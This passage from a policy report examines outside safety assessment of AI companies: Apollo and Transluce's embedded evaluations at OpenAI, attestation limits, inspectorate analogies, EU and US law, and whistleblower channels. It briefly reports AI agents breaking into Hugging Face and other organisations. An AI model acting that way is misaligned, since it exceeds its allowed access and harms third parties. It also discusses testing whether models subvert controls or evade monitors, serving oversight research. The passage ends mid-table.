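These terms are better than what outside testers had at OpenAI a year earlier. The sample contract clauses in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required written approval before any publication. One clause made the contract's own terms confidential, so a tester who signed it couldn't freely tell readers what it had agreed to. Apollo and Transluce can both describe their conditions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and made it an essential part of the deal.

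Transluce is using this freedom well. It has said that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. If other assessors do the same, readers will be able to compare a six-week visit to one company with a four-month visit to another. But conditions described against a standard may still be inadequate, and OpenAI still decides what access to give.

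The most troubling restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for its own use, though it will work with at least one. A model of that kind did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught deception reliably in the released models but missed half of it in the internal one. The public report could include only the reassuring result about the released models. Transluce is allowed to say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which would warn careful readers that something was missing, but not that it was bad news.

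The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This is a real safeguard, because the committee will see the half of the comparison that the public can't, and it won't have to rely on management's summary. But none of the terms that Transluce listed obliges the committee to respond, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether it demanded changes after reading a worrying result.

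### Testing a company's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, sets out what Apollo thinks good embedded assessment would involve. Apollo warns that such assessment may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody takes their findings into account when deciding how to develop AI. It proposes that evaluators start from specific safety claims made by the developer and try to verify or falsify them. Many of the principles come from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo calls them a minimal starting point, and wrote them for one type of risk, models secretly undermining their developers.

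At OpenAI, Apollo is testing four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Starting from claims is sensible, because readers can see exactly what the assessor checked and a company can't easily fall back on vague statements. It is less suited to finding out about things nobody thought to mention, which is the main advantage of being on site. For instance, OpenAI has made no claim about whether its monitoring staff are too tired to read alerts properly. An assessor who keeps strictly to the list might hear of such a problem and treat it as outside the assessment. It would help if the contract let assessors add a claim when they find something important.

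### The attestation rule

Much of what an embedded assessor learns comes from conversation, and OpenAI restricts what Apollo can publish from it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo writes, "We cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI provides formal attestation". An attestation is a formal statement by the company that a fact is true. Apollo does not need one if it can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to give an attestation, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

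OpenAI has approved some employees in advance to talk with Apollo's team. NPR reported that if anyone else approaches the team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

An engineer might tell one of Apollo's assessors over lunch, "When we're close to a deadline, we close most of the monitor's flags without reading them." This would bear directly on the third claim, because a low number of confirmed subversion attempts proves very little if staff don't read the flags. The table shows what might reach the public.

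| What happens next | What Apollo could publish | What readers wouldn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI attests to a version of the remark | "OpenAI attests that staff closed some flags in October without individual review." | That it was most flags, or that deadlines were the reason |
| Apollo finds logs showing that one team closed 400 flags in two minutes | The figures from the logs, unless OpenAI has them redacted | Why the team did it, and whether it is normal |
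| OpenAI declines to attest, and Apollo finds no proof | "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about how staff handle flags. This limits our confidence in the third claim." | What the statement was, and whether it was true |
| Apollo doesn't ask, because OpenAI could guess who had spoken | Nothing about the remark | That there was anything to ask about |
| The engineer isn't on the approved list | Probably nothing, because the engineer backs out when Apollo has to involve OpenAI | That someone had wanted to talk |

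The best outcome is for Apollo to use the remark as a tip and find logs it can publish, which are stronger evidence than the remark itself. But OpenAI controls whether the information gets out either way, because it decides whether Apollo can publish the remark and, by setting the scope of the assessment, whether Apollo can see the logs.

The value of an attestation depends on its wording. A statement that "some flags" were closed unread would be true even if the engineer's team had closed nine in ten that way. Apollo might know that the statement was far too mild, but couldn't say so without publishing what the engineer had told it. To avoid this, Apollo could draft the statement itself, ask OpenAI to attest to that exact text, and treat any weaker version as a refusal.

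A refusal is hard for readers to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was exaggerating, because nobody could check the remark, or because it was true and embarrassing. Apollo also has to decide how much to say about what OpenAI declined to attest to, since a specific description comes close to publishing the remark and a vague one gives readers almost no information. Readers can learn little from a single refusal but would learn more from fifteen out of twenty, so it would be useful for assessors to publish how many attestations they requested and how many the company gave as drafted, weakened or declined.

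The request can also expose the engineer. If six people handle those flags and Apollo had lunch with one of them on Tuesday, a request on Wednesday makes it obvious who the source was. A considerate assessor would wait, or collect similar remarks from several people first, but a four-month visit leaves little time for either.

### Is the rule reasonable?

There is a decent case for it. People exaggerate at lunch, repeat rumours and talk about systems they don't work on. If an assessor prints such a remark, readers may take it as established fact, and the company may not be able to disprove it. An attestation is firmer evidence, since OpenAI would have to answer for it if it turned out to be false. Some staff might talk more freely if they knew their words couldn't appear in a public report. An employee chatting with a visitor might also reveal a trade secret without realising.

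The argument from trade secrets is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI can already ask Apollo to redact confidential information. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But under the attestation rule, as Apollo describes it, OpenAI can keep an unfavourable remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, without claiming that it contains a secret.

The remaining concern is hearsay, which courts also worry about. But US federal courts generally allow an employee's remark about their own work, made while still in the job, as evidence against the employer, who can then dispute it. An assessor's report could work the same way by saying how many employees described a practice, whether they had seen it themselves, and how the company responded.

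METR and Redwood Research did something like this in August, when they reported in a footnote what several OpenAI researchers had told them about earlier message boards. Under Apollo's rule, they would have needed OpenAI's attestation or separate proof. The footnote was among the most useful parts of their report, and nobody seems to have shown that it was wrong.

The rule is defensible for a single unsupported remark, but it goes too far when several people independently describe the same practice, since what staff say about how they work is often the only evidence there is. The rule also gives the company control over testimony about itself, which an outside assessment is supposed to avoid.

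The rule followed OpenAI's announcement on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's position, the Associated Press reported, was that they had broken policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside their jobs and warned that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors much less access. They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The November rules make the lines clearer, but an engineer who has just seen a colleague lose their job after working closely with outsiders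 will probably stay well inside them.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

OpenAI's defenders fairly point out that nobody forced it to run the pilot. Mowshowitz thought people should be happy about the pilot, because its partners were credible and its questions valuable, but should also say clearly that it fell short of Altman's pledge. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time.

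Critics focused on the assessors' limited access. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. The lack of Slack access probably matters more than it sounds, because engineers who work remotely usually type the complaints that an assessor might otherwise overhear in the office. An assessor who can't read those messages misses much of what being on site is supposed to offer. Companies have good reasons not to show visitors every private message, but they could share the channels that deal with alerts and incidents.

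Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen also said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

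Chen's word "initial" may mean that OpenAI planned to widen the access later. But one part of one model's training is much less than the November announcement had promised for even the first stage of Apollo's work. That promise included selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, monitoring systems and researchers who could provide context. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was too narrow to assess the claims Apollo had taken on.

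If Meinke described the offer accurately, Nightingale is right. Apollo could still disprove the first claim by finding that one part of one training run rewarded subversion. It couldn't confirm the claim, because the problem might lie in the rest of that run or in another one. Training records also can't show whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which is what the third claim is about.

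Apollo's right to talk about its limits did at least let the public learn early about the narrower scope, which might otherwise have come out only in the final report, or not at all. But using the right also caused friction, as Chen's reply suggests, and Apollo's team may have to spend months in the same building as people who think it went to the press to win a negotiation. The talks were still going on in early December, and Transluce's six weeks were just beginning.

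## What safety inspectorates can demand

Apollo Research could complain that its access at OpenAI was too narrow, but it couldn't insist on more. Government inspectors in several older industries can insist on the access they need. A nuclear plant doesn't choose its inspectors, a bank can't exclude part of its loan book from inspection, and an aircraft maker that withholds records after a crash can expect a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. Powers like these would have helped METR and Apollo, though inspectors who had them have still missed a hole in a reactor and been lenient with the banks they supervised.

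### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, keeps its own inspectors at each one. It started this as a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, and extended it to every operating plant after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. These resident inspectors watch maintenance and safety tests, read the plant's internal problem reports and sit in on its daily meetings.

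The access rule, which FindLaw reprints, entitles inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The plant must also give them a free office, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires to have visual and acoustic privacy, so a worker can talk there without a manager seeing or hearing. Employees are not allowed to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. Another rule lets inspectors question workers in private, and lets any worker approach them privately about a suspected violation.

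If OpenAI's rule on unapproved conversations with Apollo's team applied to resident inspectors, they would have to bring in a manager every time a worker, such as a welder, came to talk to them.

The NRC heard some of the objections that AI companies now raise. When it consulted on the programme, someone suggested limiting inspectors' access to operations involving proprietary information, which the NRC found inappropriate. It also refused to let plants review inspectors' personal histories and security investigations, whereas OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff. Plants have some protection because federal employees who leak trade secrets commit a crime, which is a stronger deterrent than anything in a small non-profit's contract.

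Living near a plant for years could make an inspector too friendly with its staff. According to the NRC (2022), resident inspectors must disclose any earlier relationships with plant personnel, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years. The NRC loses some knowledge each time an inspector moves on, but evidently thinks the limit is worth it. METR and Apollo would struggle to copy these rules because their field is so small.

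The NRC also has a programme for allegations from plant staff. An employee can raise a concern with a resident inspector or phone the agency, and doesn't need proof, because the NRC defines an allegation as a claim that nobody has verified yet. A panel of NRC staff decides whether to send inspectors, open an investigation or ask the plant's owner to look into it and report back. Asking the owner is the weak option because, although the NRC tries to conceal who complained, a manager who reads about a problem with one valve may well remember who was worried about it. The programme works best when a resident inspector can check the equipment in person.

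### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The hole was about 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Only a stainless steel lining 3/8 of an inch thick kept the reactor's high-pressure cooling water from escaping through the hole. The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to support the vessel. If it had failed, the NRC explains, the reactor would have started losing coolant and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems.

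The cause was slow corrosion by boric acid, which is in the cooling water to help control the reactor. According to the NRC, water can seep through a crack and evaporate, leaving behind acid that may corrode the lid. An NRC team found evidence that the corrosion dated from at least 1998 and that the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to notice it.

Resident inspectors were at the plant during those years. A 2004 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, includes a picture of the rust and boric acid on the lid that the plant showed a resident inspector during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. Boric acid dries white, and small leaks of it are common at plants like this one, but the rust meant that steel was corroding somewhere. Filters in the plant's radiation monitors were also clogging with rust so fast that staff had to change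 them every few days.

An NRC task force concluded that the near-miss was preventable. According to the summary of its findings in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC had failed to put together information it had or could have obtained. The NRC, FirstEnergy and the rest of the industry had also failed to follow up properly on relevant experience at other plants. That experience was limited, since boric acid had damaged a reactor lid in this way only twice before, both in 1987.

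FirstEnergy also misled the NRC in writing. When the NRC asked plants in 2001 about cracks in their nozzles, the company overstated how thoroughly it had inspected the lid. In 2006, it accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, and agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC had wanted vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, but let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced this decision, though the NRC's chairman disagreed.

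Someone who had both seen the rust and read the letters would have had good reason to doubt the letters. But the information was scattered, as it was at OpenAI over the agents' message board, and more access won't solve that problem. An assessor with some people on site and others reading documents elsewhere should have each group regularly check the other's findings. Inspectors also need to recognize warning signs, which will be harder at an AI company than at Davis-Besse because the signs are newer.

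### Examiners stationed in banks

Government examiners work at the largest American banks all year. By law, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They rarely need to put officers under oath, because a bank that obstructs its examiners is likely to have difficulty getting approval the next time it wants to buy another bank.

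Banks can also show examiners confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. AI companies don't have this protection when they share legal advice with private assessors. If OpenAI gave METR a lawyer's memo about the Hugging Face break-in, people suing OpenAI could argue that it had given up its right to withhold the memo from them. This risk gives even a company that wants to be open a good reason to keep legal advice from assessors.

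In return, examiners keep almost everything secret. Their reports and ratings, known as confidential supervisory information, belong to the regulator, and a bank may not publish them without permission. Bankers are probably franker as a result, and a poor rating can't start a run on the bank. But outsiders can't judge how well the examiners do their job. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve revealed that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as its peers. Depositors had no way of knowing about these warnings, whereas readers of METR's redacted reports at least know that some information has been withheld.

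Examiners can also be reluctant to use their powers. After the financial crisis of 2008, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim interviewed New York Fed staff for his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009). Many thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and followed them up less forcefully. Staff were also afraid to speak up internally, and tended to wait for a consensus before raising a concern.

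Interviews are good at finding this kind of knowledge, since no examiner would have recorded being too deferential. Beim's interviewees described what they had seen firsthand, although hindsight after the crisis could have made them more critical. The report stayed private until the official inquiry into the crisis released it.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed as an examiner in October 2011, when it was bringing in more specialists. It assigned her to Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. By then, she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one recording, the New York Fed's senior official at Goldman described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The examiners raised the deal with Goldman gently, and one of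 Segarra's colleagues worried that the examiners might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

Segarra said she was fired for refusing to change her finding that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds in 2014. She chose what to record, and reporters chose a small part to broadcast, so the recordings can't show how often examiners behaved like this. But they are better evidence of how the examiners talked than anyone's later recollection, and they fit what Beim's interviewees had said two years before Segarra arrived.

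Goldman was legally obliged to give the examiners what they asked for, so the colleague's worry makes sense only because examiners also need to be told things they wouldn't know to ask about. METR had a similar reason to avoid annoying the companies in its Frontier Risk Report, though its position was much weaker. An assessor with a legal right to documents depends less on the company's goodwill, but still needs it.

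### Accident investigators and the party system

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It works out what probably caused an accident and recommends changes, but it doesn't write safety rules or fine anyone. Its investigators can inspect the wreckage and records, and the board can subpoena documents and witnesses and hear sworn testimony in public. A witness may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer and is there for the witness rather than to watch over them for the company. Federal law bars the use of the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

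The NTSB has only about 400 staff and can't keep an expert on every engine and flight computer. It therefore invites organisations whose people or products were involved in the accident to join the investigation as "parties". After an airliner crash, these usually include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. Parties must send people with useful technical knowledge, and may not send lawyers or insurers. Their experts work in groups led by NTSB investigators, and each group establishes the facts about one subject, such as engines or maintenance. The parties can then submit their own view of the cause, but the NTSB writes the analysis and determines the cause.

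OpenAI set the limits of METR and Redwood's investigation at the company. Under the NTSB's rules, an outside investigator would have chosen the questions and OpenAI's engineers would have helped answer them.

The obvious objection to the party system is that manufacturers help investigate accidents for which they may have to pay. In *Safety in the Skies* (1999), which the NTSB had commissioned, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, argued that lawsuits put the system's integrity at risk because the parties to an investigation were also likely to be defendants in court. They advised the NTSB to make more use of independent experts from universities and government laboratories.

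The investigation of TWA Flight 800 shows why. The aircraft, a Boeing 747, blew up off Long Island in July 1996, and investigators suspected that vapour in an overheated fuel tank had exploded. Boeing had studied overheating fuel tanks in the military version of the 747 in 1980. It was a party to the investigation throughout, but the NTSB didn't receive the study until 1999. Boeing called this an oversight, and it may have been, since a different part of the company had done the study. If so, even Boeing's own experts on the investigation didn't know about it.

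Defenders of the party system argue that investigators have nowhere else to get this expertise. Few people outside Boeing could say how a 747's fuel system behaves on a hot day, and if the NTSB excluded Boeing, it would have to send the company questions and wait for answers. RAND accepted most of this and wanted to supplement the party system rather than abolish it. The system also brings in parties with opposing interests. A pilots' union, for example, has a strong reason to object if a manufacturer tries to blame the crew. An investigation of an AI company would have no natural equivalent, since the staff have no union of that kind. A company whose systems the AI company's agents had attacked might fill that role.

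The NTSB's powers proved useful after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in mid-flight in January 2024. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair, and someone had put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it. Boeing could find no record of the removal, so investigators had to ask the people who might have been there. Two months later, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing still hadn't supplied the names of the 25 people on the team that worked on doors. Boeing provided names soon afterwards. In June, Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation without permission. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigators' information and barred the company from questioning witnesses at the public hearing, but kept it as a party to the investigation so that it still had to help.

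METR couldn't have done any of this. If a company told it that nobody had recorded who dealt with an alert, METR could publish that and hope the criticism had some effect.

### What AI regulators can compel

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers over frontier AI companies. Its rules for the most advanced models took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only encourage companies to comply, partly through what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules through the AI Office since 2 August 2026.

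Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the maker of a general-purpose model is complying. The company's legal representatives or lawyers answer the request. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

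A company that gave the AI Office an answer narrower than the question, as Anthropic did when METR asked about whistleblowing, would be taking a real legal risk, because the answer could count as "misleading". But the Commission would first have to notice that the answer was narrower, and it would still come from the company's representatives rather than the engineers who know what happened.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if it doesn't have enough information or wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can demand access to source code. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, adds that access may extend to model weights, the computers that host the model and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also make the company switch off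 any logging of what the evaluators do. Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, who work on the companies' own machines, have no right to demand that.

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a company to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

None of these three articles lets officials interview staff. The AI Office could ask OpenAI in writing why the run continued after the alert of 27 June, but it couldn't require the responders themselves to explain.

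A 2026 amendment lets AI Office officials who are inspecting a company under Article 75a ask its staff for oral explanations and record the answers. They can also enter premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. The inspection power applies to AI systems rather than to general-purpose models as such. Article 75 limits it mainly to systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

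ChatGPT is presumably covered, so officials who suspected that it broke the rules could question people at OpenAI's Dublin office. But most of the staff who train and monitor OpenAI's models work in San Francisco. The power to question staff would be even harder to use for a model that OpenAI uses only internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face incident. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the reasoning behind the amendments, the AI Office is not allowed to use a more general power to get around the limits on its inspection powers.

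The AI Office started with written questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for the makers of the riskiest models. More than 30 companies received requests, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to answer questions about their agents' break-ins at other organisations. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first test of the new powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the AI Office acted because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers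 disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and some of the most worrying events happen before a model reaches that market or involve models that never reach it.

American law requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are useful because outsiders see little of that internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require developers to let the state test a model.

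New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks, will oversee them. The department has experience examining companies on site, but under the act it will mainly receive reports.

| Law | Documents and written answers | Models | Staff |
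|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93: general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, with access up to the level employees have | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a: certain AI systems | Yes | Access to the system | Oral explanations during an inspection; officials can enter only premises in the EU |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | No | Not under the act itself |
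| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports | No | Not under the act itself |

State attorneys general can demand more under their general powers to investigate suspected lawbreaking. California's can summon witnesses as well as demand documents. An engineer who closes an alarm without reading it usually hasn't broken any law. But if the company's published framework promises that staff will review every alarm, failing to do so could violate SB 53, and the attorney general could then question staff about it. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to promise less.

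Several stronger proposals are before Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to give code, training data and model weights to a federal testing programme on request. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills puts the proposed penalties at up to $250,000 per violation per day. An assessor would learn much more from a board that could summon witnesses, as the NTSB can, than from one that could only collect reports and impose fines.

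### How far the comparison holds

Inspectors in the older industries can check for breaches of set rules. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor vessel, so anyone who recognised the leak would have known that the plant was breaking its rules. Bank examiners can check a bank's capital against a required minimum. Nobody has set a limit on how many of a monitor's flags staff at an AI company may close without reading. An inspector there would mostly have to rely on the company's own framework, and could show that the company had broken its promises but not that the promises were too weak.

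Accident investigation depends much less on such standards, which makes it the easiest of the three models to copy. An investigator doesn't need a rule about alarms to establish who saw the June alert, what they thought it meant and why the run continued. The answers might help regulators write that rule. However, an accident investigation starts only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. The NTSB can count on hearing about a plane crash, but OpenAI didn't notice its own agents' break-in when it happened.

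Finding inspectors is also difficult, even though placing two residents at each of the five largest developers would take only ten people. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and they have many companies to cover. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is smaller still, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to expand the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030. More staff would help, but they would repeat the mistake at Davis-Besse if they couldn't recognise the AI equivalent of red rust.

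The EU's rules on independence may shrink the pool further. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the company under evaluation can object to the choice. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have agreements with the companies they assess. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, and the Commission would be wrong to treat it as if it did, because most outside experts got their experience through voluntary access. The party system suggests another approach, in which people with divided loyalties help establish the facts and someone else draws the conclusions.

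AI companies also change much faster than power plants. A resident inspector can spend a year learning how one reactor works and rely on that knowledge for the next six. At an AI company, the model, the monitoring tools and the team might all be different by then. This strengthens the case for on-site inspectors, since a written request may take weeks to answer, but their knowledge also goes out of date sooner.

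The EU could fix the gap over staff fairly easily by extending to general-purpose models a power the Commission already has under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, to interview anyone who agrees. An engineer could then agree to an interview without being on a company-approved list. Because the power depends on consent, the AI Office could also use it to interview willing people in San Francisco, where it can't send inspectors. It would not force a frightened engineer to talk, or protect one who did.

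## Whistleblower channels

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the company, without management asking them to. Whistleblowers choose what to report and don't have to wait for an assessor or inspector to question them, so they can raise problems that an assessor would never have thought to ask about. But few of the channels open to whistleblowers lead to an assessor, and a report can stall in any of them.

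### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, some of the people who knew most about OpenAI were under contract not to criticise it. In May of that year, the press revealed that the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisparagement and nondisclosure terms or lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that anyone who signed would have been barred indefinitely from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts.

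Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, this put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. AIWI cites an estimate from an online post that the terms had bound more than 500 former employees. An assessor would have been wrong to take their silence as a sign that they had no complaints.

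In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". An assessor such as METR would fit this description. California and the EU have since taken steps on access to boards and regulators, but neither requires companies to give staff a route to an independent organisation.

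### From first doubt to an assessor's desk

If an engineer at a large AI company notices colleagues closing a safety monitor's alerts unread in the weeks before each release, the engineer will probably tell a manager first. In 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, reported that three-quarters of the whistleblowers it had rewarded had first tried to raise their concerns internally.

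When an engineer complains to a manager, the manager knows who complained and may be the person who told the team to hurry. The manager can also stop the complaint by promising to look into it and then forgetting, and nobody else will know that the engineer said anything. Going higher up doesn't always help, as two OpenAI employees reportedly found when they emailed executives about poor monitoring.

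A hotline or web form leaves a record and may let the engineer stay anonymous, but that anonymity is limited because only a few people could know what the engineer knows. The first reader is likely to work in compliance, human resources or the legal department, and may not be able to judge whether unread alerts matter. A company's lawyers also have to consider its liability.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to share reports from their anonymous internal channel with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those the report accuses. Directors can overrule executives, but the law doesn't require them to act on the reports. A quarterly report could also arrive too late. In the Hugging Face incident, about two weeks passed between the first weekend alert and the break-in.

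If the engineer goes to a regulator instead, management no longer controls what happens to the report. California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority. Whoever takes the call has to understand why unread alerts are dangerous, and the attorney general's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. But understanding the report may not be enough. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless a company has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

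People with a professional connection to an AI model's developer can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office in any EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions while the sender stays anonymous. This helps because first reports often leave out details an investigator needs. An engineer might write that "the team ignores alerts" without saying which monitor or which weeks.

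Support organisations such as AIWI and The Signals Network help whistleblowers but don't usually investigate their concerns. AIWI puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free. It advises people to get legal advice before raising a concern, even internally, because their protection depends on what they have signed and whom they tell. A careful lawyer may well advise the engineer to say nothing, which may be good advice for the engineer but means nobody else will hear about the alerts. Companies don't always welcome these groups. AIWI says one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at the company's employees (Transformer, *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

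Insiders now commonly raise concerns through the press. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which they did so anonymously. In one, from April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Even if a reporter keeps a source's name secret, the company may work out who it was. AIWI's list also includes a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to find out which employees had seen leaked information.

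Journalists also choose stories for their readers. A few hundred unread alerts might not interest an editor until something goes wrong. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, got far more attention in September 2026 by publicly resigning from Anthropic. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His accusation showed how worried a well-placed insider was, but it gave an assessor very little to check.

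A private assessor is therefore likely to learn about the alerts from a news story, if at all. Reports to California's attorney general are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of them each year, but this will be too late and too general for most investigations. The engineer could contact METR or Apollo Research, but SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, not to outside assessors.

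### The law in December 2026

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that whistleblower laws tend to apply only when a person reports on an appropriate subject and follows the established procedure. The table shows how the main laws, and one bill, handle these two requirements.

| | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
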